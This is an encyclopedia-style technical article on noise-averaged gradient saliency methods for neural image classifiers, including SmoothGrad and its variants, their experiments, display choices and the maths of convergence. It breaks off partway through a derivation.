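# Smoothed and noise-averaged gradient attribution for neural classifiers

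## What does the gradient of a class score show, and why do gradient maps look noisy?

Smoothed gradient attribution is a family of methods for explaining single predictions of a neural classifier. Each method averages the classifier's gradient over many slightly different inputs. The gradient measures how strongly the classifier's output reacts to a small change in each input feature. Researchers developed these methods mainly for images, where the features are pixels and the result can be viewed as a picture. Averaging became popular because the plain gradient of a deep network often looks like scattered bright dots, with at best a rough outline of the object.

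A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel values, and computes a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Most networks then pass the scores through a softmax, which converts them to positive numbers that add up to one and that users read as probabilities. Explanation methods usually work with the score before the softmax, written f(x) for one chosen class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used this score to search for images that maximise the output for a class, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

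### The gradient as a local weight vector

A classifier with two features and the linear score f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1 has the same gradient, or list of partial derivatives, at every input. It is (3, −0.5), the weight vector. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) uses the gradient of the class probability and interprets its entries in the same way. The sign of an entry indicates whether the prediction rises or falls when the feature increases, and the absolute value indicates by how much.

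Sensitivity of this kind differs from contribution. At the input (0.1, 4), the first feature adds 0.3 to the score and the second subtracts 2, so the second has a much larger effect on the score here, although its gradient entry is six times smaller in magnitude. Contributions are measured relative to a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the score falls from 1 to −0.7, and the contributions 0.3 and −2 sum to this change of −1.7. Attributions are the numbers that express each feature's part in the prediction, and they satisfy completeness if they sum to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. The gradient entries sum to 2.5, so they do not satisfy completeness.

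A deep network is not linear, but close to a given input it may behave almost as if it were. Taylor's theorem makes this precise. For a small displacement h,

f(x + h) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·h + R(h),

where ∇f(x) is the gradient and R(h) is the remainder, the error of the linear approximation. If f has continuous second derivatives, R(h) equals ½ hᵀH(z)h for some point z on the segment between x and x + h. H is the Hessian, the square table of all second partial derivatives; its entry in row i and column j tells how fast the derivative for feature i changes as feature j changes. A function is Lipschitz if some constant L limits its steepness everywhere, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two inputs. When the gradient itself is Lipschitz with constant M, the remainder is at most ½M‖h‖², and halving the step cuts this bound to a quarter.

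Simonyan and colleagues used the first-order expansion to apply the linear interpretation to convolutional networks. They computed the derivative of the class score with a single backward pass, arranged its entries in the shape of the image, took absolute values, and kept the largest value among the colour channels of each pixel. The result is called a gradient map, saliency map or sensitivity map. Each map they displayed was the mean of ten maps computed on cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

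Gradient maps carry information about where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to start a colour segmentation, drew a box around the segment, and entered the boxes in the ILSVRC-2013 localisation challenge. Using a network trained only on image labels, without boxes, they reached a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The result also depended on the segmentation step, because the map often covers only the most distinctive part of an object.

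### Linear regions

Many image classifiers are ReLU networks. They alternate affine maps (weighted sums plus a constant) with rectified linear units, which output max(0, a) for an input a. For any input, each unit is either on or off. While this pattern stays fixed, the whole network computes a single affine function, because a chain of affine maps is also affine. A set of inputs on which the network computes the same affine function is called a linear region, and the gradient is constant inside it. At the region's border, a unit switches on or off and the gradient jumps, but the score stays continuous because the switching unit's output is zero at that point.

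For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂. Where x₁ is larger, the score is 2x₁ − x₂ and the gradient is (2, −1). Where x₂ is larger, the score is x₂ and the gradient is (0, 1). The inputs (0.51, 0.50) and (0.49, 0.50) are nearly identical and have similar scores, 0.52 and 0.50, but between them the gradient for x₁ drops from 2 to 0 and the gradient for x₂ changes sign.

Within a linear region of a ReLU network, the first-order Taylor formula for the score is exact. The gradient jumps at the border between regions, but the Hessian cannot be used to predict the jump because it is zero on both sides. The score is Lipschitz, but its gradient generally is not, so the quadratic bound on the Taylor remainder fails as soon as a step crosses a border.

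Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, point out that the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, and that discontinuities of the gradient multiply with it. The number of regions doesn't determine how densely their borders lie near real data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures this as the average density of non-linearities over a dataset, and relates it to the network's total variation through a bound.

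### Saturation

A feature can matter greatly and still have a gradient near zero. Suppose a classifier recognises zebras by their stripes, but the score hardly rises once an image has enough of them. In a photograph full of stripes, fading one slightly would barely change the score, while removing them all would make it collapse. The gradient is near zero because it measures only the effect of very small changes, and the score is almost flat around this photograph. Baehrens and colleagues noted the extreme case, in which the class probability is constant around an input and the explanation vector is zero.

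Saturation explains why important pixels may be dark in a gradient map, but does not by itself explain why unimportant ones are bright. It can make the background look brighter, however, because shrinking the gradients on the object changes the scale of a display that is set by the largest entry. Methods that average gradients along a path from a baseline mainly address saturation.

### Rival explanations of the noise

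*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) described gradient maps as highlighting pixels that look randomly selected to a human eye. Part of this impression comes from how the map is displayed. A few pixels have much higher gradients than the rest, and the map may come out almost black unless these values are capped, as Smilkov and colleagues did at the 99th percentile. The display does not explain the speckle itself, and researchers have not agreed on what does. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still called it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

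The map may be faithful, and the network may really rely on scattered pixels. Every gradient map is faithful in the literal sense that backpropagation computes the derivative correctly, but researchers dispute whether the scattered sensitivities have anything to do with how the network tells classes apart.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixel values and trained a convolutional network on these images. The patch carries no information about the class, and test accuracy did not change significantly, yet the gradient maps were clearly nonzero inside it. Kim and colleagues concluded that gradient maps can be untruthful, though they added that not all of the noise necessarily falls on irrelevant features.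 The maps may still be correct as measures of the score's sensitivity to each pixel. In the quantitative version of the experiment, all images carried the same patch, so training did not push the network to become insensitive to changes there, and altering the patch may well change the score. The experiment does show that bright pixels do not necessarily help with the task.

Smilkov and colleagues proposed instead that the derivative fluctuates sharply at small scales, so its value at any single input is partly accidental. They took an image x, drew one noise image ε with standard deviation 0.01, and moved in a straight line from x to x + ε. Along the line, they recorded the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel, as fractions of the largest entry in the gradient. The two end images look the same to a human, and the network classified every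 image on the line correctly, but the three derivatives changed substantially. They presented this as an example, which covers only one pixel in one image along one random direction, and called their explanation of the noise a conjecture.

Balduzzi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect such behaviour, although they were studying why deep networks are hard to train. They built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. The derivative looks like white noise with 24 layers. With one hidden layer it behaves like a random walk, because each threshold the input passes adds one random weight, so neighbouring inputs have similar gradients.

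A gradient is the sum, over all paths through the network whose units are all on, of the product of the weights along each path. For two typical inputs, half of the units in a layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Each layer therefore halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common, and the correlation between their gradients falls as 1/2ᴸ for L layers. At ten layers it is below 0.001. Residual networks, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output, lose correlation far more slowly. With batch normalisation and 100 layers, the theory gives a typical correlation of 0.7 or 0.1, depending on how strongly the layers' own contributions are scaled down.

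Much of this may not apply to a gradient map of a trained classifier. The analysis holds at random initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The formula also assumes that the two inputs' activation patterns overlap no more than they would by chance, whereas an image and a faintly noisy copy of it share most of their pattern. In the one-dimensional experiment, gradients did lose correlation between close neighbours, which were only about 0.016 apart, but the experiment used an untrained toy network.

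Smilkov and colleagues measured how one pixel's derivative varies from input to input, which does not by itself explain speckle, the variation from pixel to pixel within one map. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) connect the two in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They prove that when neighbouring features correlate strongly, as pixels do, sharp transitions in the function go together with fine spatial grain in its gradient. They then trained networks that differed only in the activation function, which ranged from a heavily smoothed ReLU to the ordinary one. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, with ten random seeds for each dataset, the maps became grainier on average as the activation approached the ordinary ReLU. Because these networks were trained, the result is better evidence than the shattering theorem that the grain comes from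 the function itself. But if the grain does come from the function, the fluctuations are a real property of the model, which weakens the contrast between a faithful map and a fluctuating derivative.

Differentiation exaggerates small, rapid ripples in a class score, so the ripples may not be important even if they stand out in a gradient map. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe the gradient as a high-pass filter because it multiplies each wave in the function by the wave's frequency. A ripple of 0.01·sin(1000x) shifts a score by at most 0.01, but its slope swings between −10 and 10. A map can therefore consist largely of ripples that would hardly ever change a prediction.

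Kim and colleagues instead attributed the noise to activations that have little to do with the decision but still pass through the ReLUs. A pixel has a nonzero gradient only if some unit connected to it is active in every layer, and units that respond to the background are often active. In 100 correctly classified images, they switched off background or object activations in random order and found that losing the object's activations reduced the winning class's margin much more. Yet on visual inspection, the feature maps seemed to retain background and object to a similar degree, which they left to later work to measure. They also saw small irrelevant gradients in the upper layers grow through repeated multiplication on the way back to the input.

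Their remedy, Rectified Gradient, lets the gradient through a unit only if the product of the unit's activation and its gradient exceeds a threshold. The resulting maps are much cleaner, but that is only weak evidence for the diagnosis. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) traces a bias in these maps to the last step, a multiplication by the input, which suppresses pixels whose value is zero. The method still removes noise without that step, according to the same paper.

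The architecture may also add noise. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, followed the gradient backwards through a ResNet50 and found that its fine-grained content jumped at each max-pooling step. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in a small window, so the backward pass sends the whole gradient to one position and none to its neighbours. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling changed the result markedly. This part of the noise cannot reflect anything the network has learned. When Muzellec and colleagues removed the high spatial frequencies from the gradient, the first-order Taylor formula predicted the score at nearby inputs almost as well as it did with the full gradient, and better than with shuffled, random or zero gradients.

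### What the explanations imply for averaging

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. The effect depends on which explanation of the speckle is correct. If the scattered pixels are central to the decision, averaging destroys information, and the smoother map describes the model less well. If the speckle comes from rapid fluctuations of the derivative, averaging should largely cancel them and leave the stable part of the gradient, provided that the noise is large enough to span the fluctuations but too small to change what the image shows.

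Irrelevant activations should be harder to remove by averaging over noisy copies. A unit that responds to the background of an image will mostly respond to the background of the noisy copies too, so its contribution remains in the average. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found in the patch experiment that SmoothGrad still assigned a non-trivial amount of attribution to the uninformative corner. Saturation should also persist under light noise, because the gradients of all the copies are near zero on a plateau.

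Averaging gradients over noisy inputs should partly correct the effect of max-pooling, because the noise changes which position in a window has the largest value and so spreads the gradient over several positions. Averaging may also blur the map. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) derives that noise on the input of a convolutional network shifts the attribution pattern in space, and the mean of shifted patterns is wider and fainter than any one of them.

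Even when cancellation works as intended, it can hide a feature that affects the score. In the two-region example above, symmetric noise around the input (0.5, 0.5) puts half of the copies on each side of the border. Their gradients, (2, −1) and (0, 1), average to (1, 0). The second feature therefore receives no attribution, although increasing it lowers the score on one side of the border and raises it on the other.

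## How is a noise-averaged gradient map computed, and which variants exist?

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an input. It requires a trained network and access to its gradients, but doesn't change the network. Most variants keep this scheme and differ in where they add the noise or how they combine the gradients.

### The SmoothGrad procedure

The user first chooses an input x, a class with score f, a noise level σ and a sample count n.

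1. Draw a noise vector ε₁. Its entries are independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, one for each input feature. A colour image needs one value for each colour channel of each pixel.
2. Add the noise vector to the input, which gives the noisy copy x + ε₁.
3. Run the network on this copy and compute the gradient of the class score, ∇f(x + ε₁), with a backward pass. The class stays the same for every copy, even if the network would assign some copies to another class.
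4. Repeat the first three steps with fresh noise until there are n gradients.
5. Average the n gradients separately for each feature.

As a formula,

SG(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇f(x + εⱼ), with εⱼ ~ N(0, σ²I) and j running from 1 to n.

Here, I is the identity matrix, so the noise on different features is independent. Smilkov and colleagues wanted a Gaussian-weighted average of the gradient over the neighbourhood of x. Nobody can compute this average exactly for an input with many thousands of features, so they approximated it with n random samples. This takes n backward passes instead of one.

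The score 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂ from the previous section shows the effect. Its gradient jumps from (2, −1) at (0.51, 0.50) to (0, 1) at (0.49, 0.50). With σ = 0.1, x₁ is larger than x₂ in about 53% of the noisy copies of the first input and about 47% of those of the second. Averaged over very many copies, the gradient is about (1.06, −0.06) for the first input and (0.94, 0.06) for the second, so the jump almost disappears. However, neither average is close to the plain gradient at its own input, so neither measures how the score responds to a very small change there.

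### The original experiments

Smilkov and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on two convolutional networks: Inception v3, for ILSVRC-2013 photographs, and a small network for the handwritten digits of MNIST. To compare noise levels, they computed maps for five photographs of gazelles, with 50 noisy copies of each. Noise of 10% to 20% of the input's value range seemed to balance the sharpness of the map against keeping the structure of the image, though the best level differed between images.

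The maps also became smoother as the sample count grew, but Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond n = 50. Similarly, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* that an example map for the network VGG16 settled at around 50 to 70 copies. The next section covers the theory of how fast the sampling error shrinks. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 20 copies, while *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* keeps the 2017 settings of 50 copies and 10% noise. The latter paper scores the influence of a training image on a test prediction and applies these settings to the gradient of that score with respect to the training image's pixels.

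Smilkov and colleagues then compared SmoothGrad with three other methods on a random sample of 200 images: the plain gradient; Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline; and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values at the ReLUs during the backward pass. They found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. They could not explain this difference but suggested that noise may affect textures unequally.

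A second comparison used images with two objects, such as a cat and a dog. For each image, one map was computed per class, both maps were scaled to values between 0 and 1, and one was subtracted from the other. A method that separates the classes well should give a difference that is positive on one object and negative on the other. SmoothGrad looked best on the examples and Guided Backpropagation worst.

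All of these findings rest on visual judgement, because there was no ground truth to score the maps against. Judging maps by coherence also assumes that the network uses the object to classify the image. If a classifier recognised gazelles partly by the grass around them, a correct map would highlight the grass and look incoherent.

Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding random noise to training images, an old technique against overfitting, makes the plain gradient map of the trained network cleaner. They compared all four combinations of training with or without noise and computing the map with or without noise. The effects seemed to add up, and the maps with noise at both stages looked the most coherent. Training with noise produces a different network, whose gradient may itself be smoother, whereas SmoothGrad only averages the gradients of an existing network. They also suggested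 penalising large partial derivatives, or large differences between the derivatives of neighbouring pixels, during training. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) continues in this direction by combining adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to mislead it, with smoothing of the network's internal feature maps.

### Turning the average into a picture

The procedure produces a signed number for each colour channel of each pixel. Displaying these numbers as brightness or colour involves several choices.

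The user must first decide whether to keep the gradient's sign or take absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, and they suggested a possible reason. If a network recognises a dark ball on a bright background, making the ball brighter lowers the score, so the gradient on the ball is negative. For a bright ball on a dark background, it is positive. The sign then depends on whether the ball is darker or brighter than its background, and is little help in judging whether the ball matters. MNIST digits are always white, so a positive gradient there means that more white at that pixel supports the class. Taking absolute values would hide which pixels support the class and which oppose it.

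The gradients for the colour channels also have to be combined into one value per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value among the channels, as Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) describe in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*. If a pixel has gradient 0.5 for red, 0 for green and −0.5 for blue, this rule gives 0.5, whereas a sum gives zero and makes the pixel look irrelevant. Ayyar and colleagues display the result with a colour scale from blue to red and lay it over the photograph. The edges of the photograph show through the overlay, which can make a vague map look more precise than it is.

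Capping at the 99th percentile keeps a few outliers from darkening the whole map. If one gradient entry is 100 and all others lie between 0 and 5, an uncapped linear grey scale shows every other pixel at 5% brightness or less. But capping also puts about 500 pixels of a 224 × 224 image at full brightness, so the viewer cannot tell which of them has the largest gradient. And because each map is scaled to its own maximum, a map with tiny gradients everywhere can look as bright as another image's map with large gradients.

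Some methods also multiply the map by the input. For a linear score, this gives each pixel's contribution instead of its weight, and it often produces a sharper picture. But as Smilkov and colleagues note, part of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself, since an edge between black and white in the input creates an edge in the product even if the gradient map has none. Pixels with value zero also stay dark, so if zero encodes black, the map of a black ball on a white background never highlights the ball, even when the network recognises it correctly. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour, as it does for many image networks, pixels of average colour vanish instead, and black ones may be prominent.

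### Choosing the noise level

The recommended noise level of 10% to 20% is a fraction of the range of input values, so σ = 0.1 can mean different amounts of noise. It is 10% if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only about 2% for normalised ImageNet images, whose range Zhou and colleagues give as −2.12 to 2.64. *NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) defines the range as the largest minus the smallest value in each image, while Zhou and colleagues use the limits of the dataset. At the same percentage, a foggy photograph that spans half of the dataset's range receives half as much noise under the *NoiseGrad* definition.

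The recommended noise level is surprisingly high if the purpose is only to cancel small-scale fluctuations. Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated such fluctuations with noise of standard deviation 0.01, which is at most a tenth of the recommended level when the pixel range is 1 or more. Bykov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% often moves the copies across the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and that classification accuracy drops significantly. They concluded that SmoothGrad also collects gradients from the boundary, where they expect the class score to be steepest, and that this may be part of why it works. The drop in accuracy also means that part of the average comes from images that the network no longer classifies correctly.

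### Noise outside the valid range and AdaptGrad

Gaussian noise can push pixel values outside the valid range. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.2, a medium grey pixel (0.5) leaves the range in about 1% of the noisy copies, a bright pixel (0.9) in 31%, and a white pixel (1) in half. Zhou and colleagues measured this on 1,000 ImageNet images, using 20% noise and 50 copies of each image. Every image had pixels out of range, and on average 12.62% of the noisy pixel values were invalid.

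Zhou and colleagues argue that gradients at such inputs are meaningless and leave a residue in the map that no number of copies can remove. Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each input value its own noise level, which depends on the distance to the nearer end of the range:

σᵢ = min(xᵢ − x_min, x_max − xᵢ) / (√2 · erf⁻¹((1 + c)/2)).

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which gives the probability that a Gaussian value falls within a certain distance of its mean, and c is a confidence level. The other steps are the same as in SmoothGrad. At the recommended c = 0.95, the denominator is about 2.24, and a noisy value has at most a 2.5% chance of leaving the range. In the example above, the pixel of 0.9 gets σ = 0.045, and the medium grey pixel gets 0.22, slightly more than before.

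Zhou and colleagues tested AdaptGrad by measuring the sparseness of its maps, or how strongly the attribution concentrates on a few pixels. On VGG16, AdaptGrad scored 0.561, the plain gradient 0.542 and SmoothGrad 0.533. The order was the same on Inception v3 and ResNet50, with smaller gaps. AdaptGrad also had higher sparseness than SmoothGrad when both were combined with Integrated Gradients or with multiplication by the input. It did better on a second measure, based on the entropy of the map, in five of six comparisons; the exception used Integrated Gradients. In the example images, its maps showed finer detail and looked clean with only ten noisy copies.

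These results do not establish that AdaptGrad describes the model better. A map concentrated on a few wrong pixels is also very sparse, and Zhou and colleagues call the measures indirect. They define the "inherent noise" of a smoothing method as the probability that a noisy input leaves the valid range. Their proof that AdaptGrad has less inherent noise therefore follows from the choice of σᵢ and does not show that the map contains less speckle. A noisy copy can also stay within the valid range without resembling a photograph.

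Under this formula, a pure black or pure white pixel receives no noise because its distance to the nearer end of the range is zero. Its gradient still varies between copies because other pixels change, but if every pixel in the image is black or white, all copies are identical and AdaptGrad returns the plain gradient. MNIST images come close to this case. In an MNIST test of how maps respond when a constant is added to all inputs, AdaptGrad scored 0.3480, the plain gradient 0.3483 and SmoothGrad 0.3625. Zhou and colleagues interpret this result as a sign that AdaptGrad behaves normally, but its score may be close to the plain gradient's partly because it added hardly any noise. They acknowledge that AdaptGrad may leave more of the original gradient noise in the map because the nearer end of the range determines σᵢ.

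### Squares and variances

SmoothGrad averages signed gradients, so positive and negative values cancel. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines VarGrad as the variance of the noisy gradients. Both variants work feature by feature on the same n gradients as SmoothGrad, so they need no additional backward passes.

The three quantities are closely related. Let gⱼ be the gradient for one feature in copy j, and let ḡ be the mean over all copies, which is the SmoothGrad value. Writing gⱼ as ḡ + (gⱼ − ḡ) and expanding the square gives

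(1/n) Σⱼ gⱼ² = ḡ² + 2ḡ · (1/n) Σⱼ (gⱼ − ḡ) + (1/n) Σⱼ (gⱼ − ḡ)².

The middle term is zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero. What remains is

SmoothGrad-Squared = SmoothGrad² + VarGrad.

The identity holds for the population variance, which divides by n. Some software divides by n − 1 instead, which multiplies every VarGrad value by n/(n − 1) but does not change the ranking of features. If the standard deviation of the gradient is much larger than the magnitude of its mean for most features, the squared-mean term is relatively small and SmoothGrad-Squared is nearly equal to VarGrad.

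Suppose feature A has gradients of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 over five noisy copies, and feature B has gradients of 3, −3, 3, −3, 0.

| Quantity | Feature A | Feature B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean (SmoothGrad) | 1 | 0 | A |
| Mean absolute value | 1 | 2.4 | B |
| Mean square (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 1 | 7.2 | B |
| Variance (VarGrad) | 0 | 7.2 | B |

The signed mean ranks A first and assigns zero to B, while the other three rank B first. Raising A always raises the score by the same amount, whereas B has a strong effect whose direction depends on the rest of the input. The signed mean is better for finding features that push the score in a consistent direction. The mean absolute value or the mean square is better for finding features to which the score is sensitive in either direction.

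VarGrad measures only how much the sensitivity changes around the input. It gives A zero, and would even if the gradient of A were 100 in every copy. For a linear classifier, VarGrad is zero for all features, however large their weights. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) generalises this point by expressing VarGrad as a series that does not contain the gradient itself.

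The order of operations also matters. In the example, taking absolute values after averaging, as a display step, gives 1 and 0, while taking them before averaging gives 1 and 2.4. Squaring the finished SmoothGrad map gives B a value of 0, whereas SmoothGrad-Squared gives it 7.2.

When speckle in a gradient map comes from a pixel's derivative fluctuating around zero, the signed average approaches zero as n grows, but the mean square approaches the variance of the fluctuations. SmoothGrad-Squared therefore measures the size of these fluctuations rather than removing them. Its map looks smoother because an average over many copies varies less by chance than a single draw.

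According to Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, the released SmoothGrad code computed SmoothGrad-Squared by default, although the original SmoothGrad publication does not describe that variant. Anyone who ran the code with its default settings and cited the published formula would have reported the wrong method. This matters because Hooker and colleagues found that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad far outperformed plain SmoothGrad when they removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the network. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) adds versions that combine squaring with multiplication by the input.

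Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For a smoothed gradient map, a reader would need to know at least the noise level and its unit, the sample count, the step at which absolute values or squares are taken, and any multiplication by the input.

### Noise on the weights

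NoiseGrad perturbs the network's weights instead of the input. Bykov and colleagues multiply each weight by its own random factor, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. They then compute the gradient map at the original input and average the maps over many perturbed networks. They describe these networks as a crude approximation to a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over networks compatible with the training data. Their motivation comes from the hypothesis about decision boundaries, since weight noise moves the boundary towards the image, whereas input noise moves the image.

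They set the noise level by its effect on accuracy. The relative accuracy drop is

AD(σ) = 1 − (ACC(σ) − ACC(∞)) / (ACC(0) − ACC(∞)),

where ACC(σ) is the accuracy with weight noise σ, ACC(0) the original accuracy and ACC(∞) the accuracy of guessing. Bykov and colleagues recommend a drop of about 5%. A ten-class network with 90% accuracy and a chance level of 10% would fall to 86%. In their experiments, the maps located the object better and better until the drop reached about 5%, and worse beyond it. This supports the rule of thumb, but it is weak evidence for the boundary hypothesis, since an intermediate optimum would also be expected if averaging merely cancelled fluctuations until the noise damaged the network.

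FusionGrad combines both kinds of noise by averaging the gradients over several noisy inputs for each perturbed network, then averaging the results over the networks. Bykov and colleagues suggest halving both noise levels and report that ten samples are enough. Using ten networks and ten noisy inputs per network takes 100 gradient computations.

The methods were evaluated on MNIST digits placed on randomly chosen CIFAR photographs, so the background carries no information about the class. The results below are averages over 256 test images for a small residual network, with noise levels set by the rules above.

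| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sensitivity to input changes (lower is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

Localisation is the share of the highest-ranked pixels that lie in a box around the digit. To measure faithfulness, Bykov and colleagues repeatedly blacked out 32 pixels and correlated the change in the score with the sum of those pixels' attributions. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map under small random changes to the input.

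Most of the gain in localisation comes from averaging of any kind, since SmoothGrad alone accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.11 improvement. Noise on the weights makes the largest difference to stability. The gains in faithfulness are small compared with the reported spread of about 0.15. Localisation is also an imperfect measure of how well a map describes the model. A network can be sensitive to an uninformative background, as the experiment with random corner patches in the previous section showed, so a map might score higher by hiding this sensitivity.

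A SmoothGrad map comes from the network that made the prediction, whereas a NoiseGrad map averages over copies of that network with perturbed weights, some of which may classify the input differently. This makes NoiseGrad more useful for finding features that many similar networks rely on than for auditing one particular network. Perturbing the weights also takes more computation than perturbing the input, because a network usually has many more weights than an image has pixels. Zhou and colleagues found little benefit from the extra computation. In their tests, NoiseGrad raised sparseness only from 0.542 to 0.552 on VGG16 and left it unchanged on ResNet50, and they saw no substantial visual improvement in the maps.

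### Smoothing other attribution methods

One can average any attribution map over the noisy copies, not just the plain gradient. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) studies such averages for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides each unit's share among the units that feed it.

Smilkov and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation and found the maps more coherent in both cases. Integrated Gradients multiplies the difference between the input and a baseline x′ by the average gradient on the straight line between them. The smoothed version repeats this for each noisy copy x + εⱼ, using the line from the baseline to that copy. The number of gradients required is the number of points on each line times the number of noisy copies. Hooker and colleagues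 used 25 points and 15 copies, or 375 gradients per map.

Smoothing also changes what the attributions add up to. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so the attributions for copy j sum to f(x + εⱼ) − f(x′). The averaged attributions therefore sum to

(1/n) Σⱼ f(x + εⱼ) − f(x′),

which is the average score of the noisy copies minus the score at the baseline. For f(x) = x² with x = 1, x′ = 0 and σ = 0.2, this sum approaches 1.04 as n grows, while the actual difference in score is 1. The discrepancy is small here, but it can be large for a classifier whose score falls sharply under noise. In that case the smoothed attributions divide up a score that the network never gave to the original image.

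Smooth Grad-CAM++ applies noise averaging to Grad-CAM++, which works with the network's internal feature maps instead of the input pixels. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each of which records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer's feature maps, averages it over all positions to get one weight per map, and displays the positive part of the weighted sum of the maps. Grad-CAM++ refines the weights by keeping only positive gradients and giving each position its own coefficient, calculated from second and third derivatives of the class score.

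*Smooth Grad-CAM++* (Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues, 2019) averages the first, second and third derivatives over noisy copies of the input and inserts the averages into the Grad-CAM++ formulas. The result differs from an average of finished Grad-CAM++ maps because the formulas contain a ratio and discard negative values. For example, if a derivative is 3 in one copy and −3 in another, discarding negatives after averaging gives 0, while discarding them first gives 1.5. The published formula for the smoothed coefficients also has the first derivative in the numerator, where the paper's formula for Grad-CAM++ has the second. Omeiza and colleagues do not comment on the change, so it may be a misprint, and a reimplementation could follow either version.

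The evaluation of Smooth Grad-CAM++ used VGG16 with five noisy copies of each image and σ = 0.3, and relied on judging a few images by eye. The maps covered more of a dog and more of a water bird's legs than those of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. With so few images and no measurements, the evidence is weaker than for SmoothGrad. Smilkov and colleagues also needed 50 copies before gradient maps settled, although the coarser grid of a late feature layer may need fewer.

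## What does the noise average converge to, and how many samples does it need?

Two runs of SmoothGrad on the same image give slightly different maps because each run draws its own noise. As the sample count n grows, the maps approach a common limit, the expected map E[∇f(x + ε)], where E denotes the average over all noise vectors ε. For standard neural classifiers, this limit is the gradient of another function, the smoothed score

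f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The smoothed score at x is the average of the class score f over all noisy copies of x. It is the convolution of f with a Gaussian, which blurs f across the space of inputs rather than blurring the pixels of one image.

### Averaging the gradient and differentiating the average

With a single feature, the proof takes two steps. Let φ_σ be the Gaussian density with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and write z for the noisy copy x + ε. Then

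f_σ(x) = ∫ f(z) φ_σ(z − x) dz.

1. Differentiate with respect to x. Only the density contains x, and its derivative is φ_σ(z − x)·(z − x)/σ². This gives f_σ′(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ².
2. Integrate by parts. The factor φ_σ(z − x)·(z − x)/σ² is also minus the derivative of the density with respect to z, so the derivative can move from the density to f. This gives f_σ′(x) = E[f′(x + ε)]. The boundary terms vanish if f grows no faster than a polynomial, because the Gaussian tails fall much faster.

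With several features, the same steps apply to each coordinate while the others stay fixed, so

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)].

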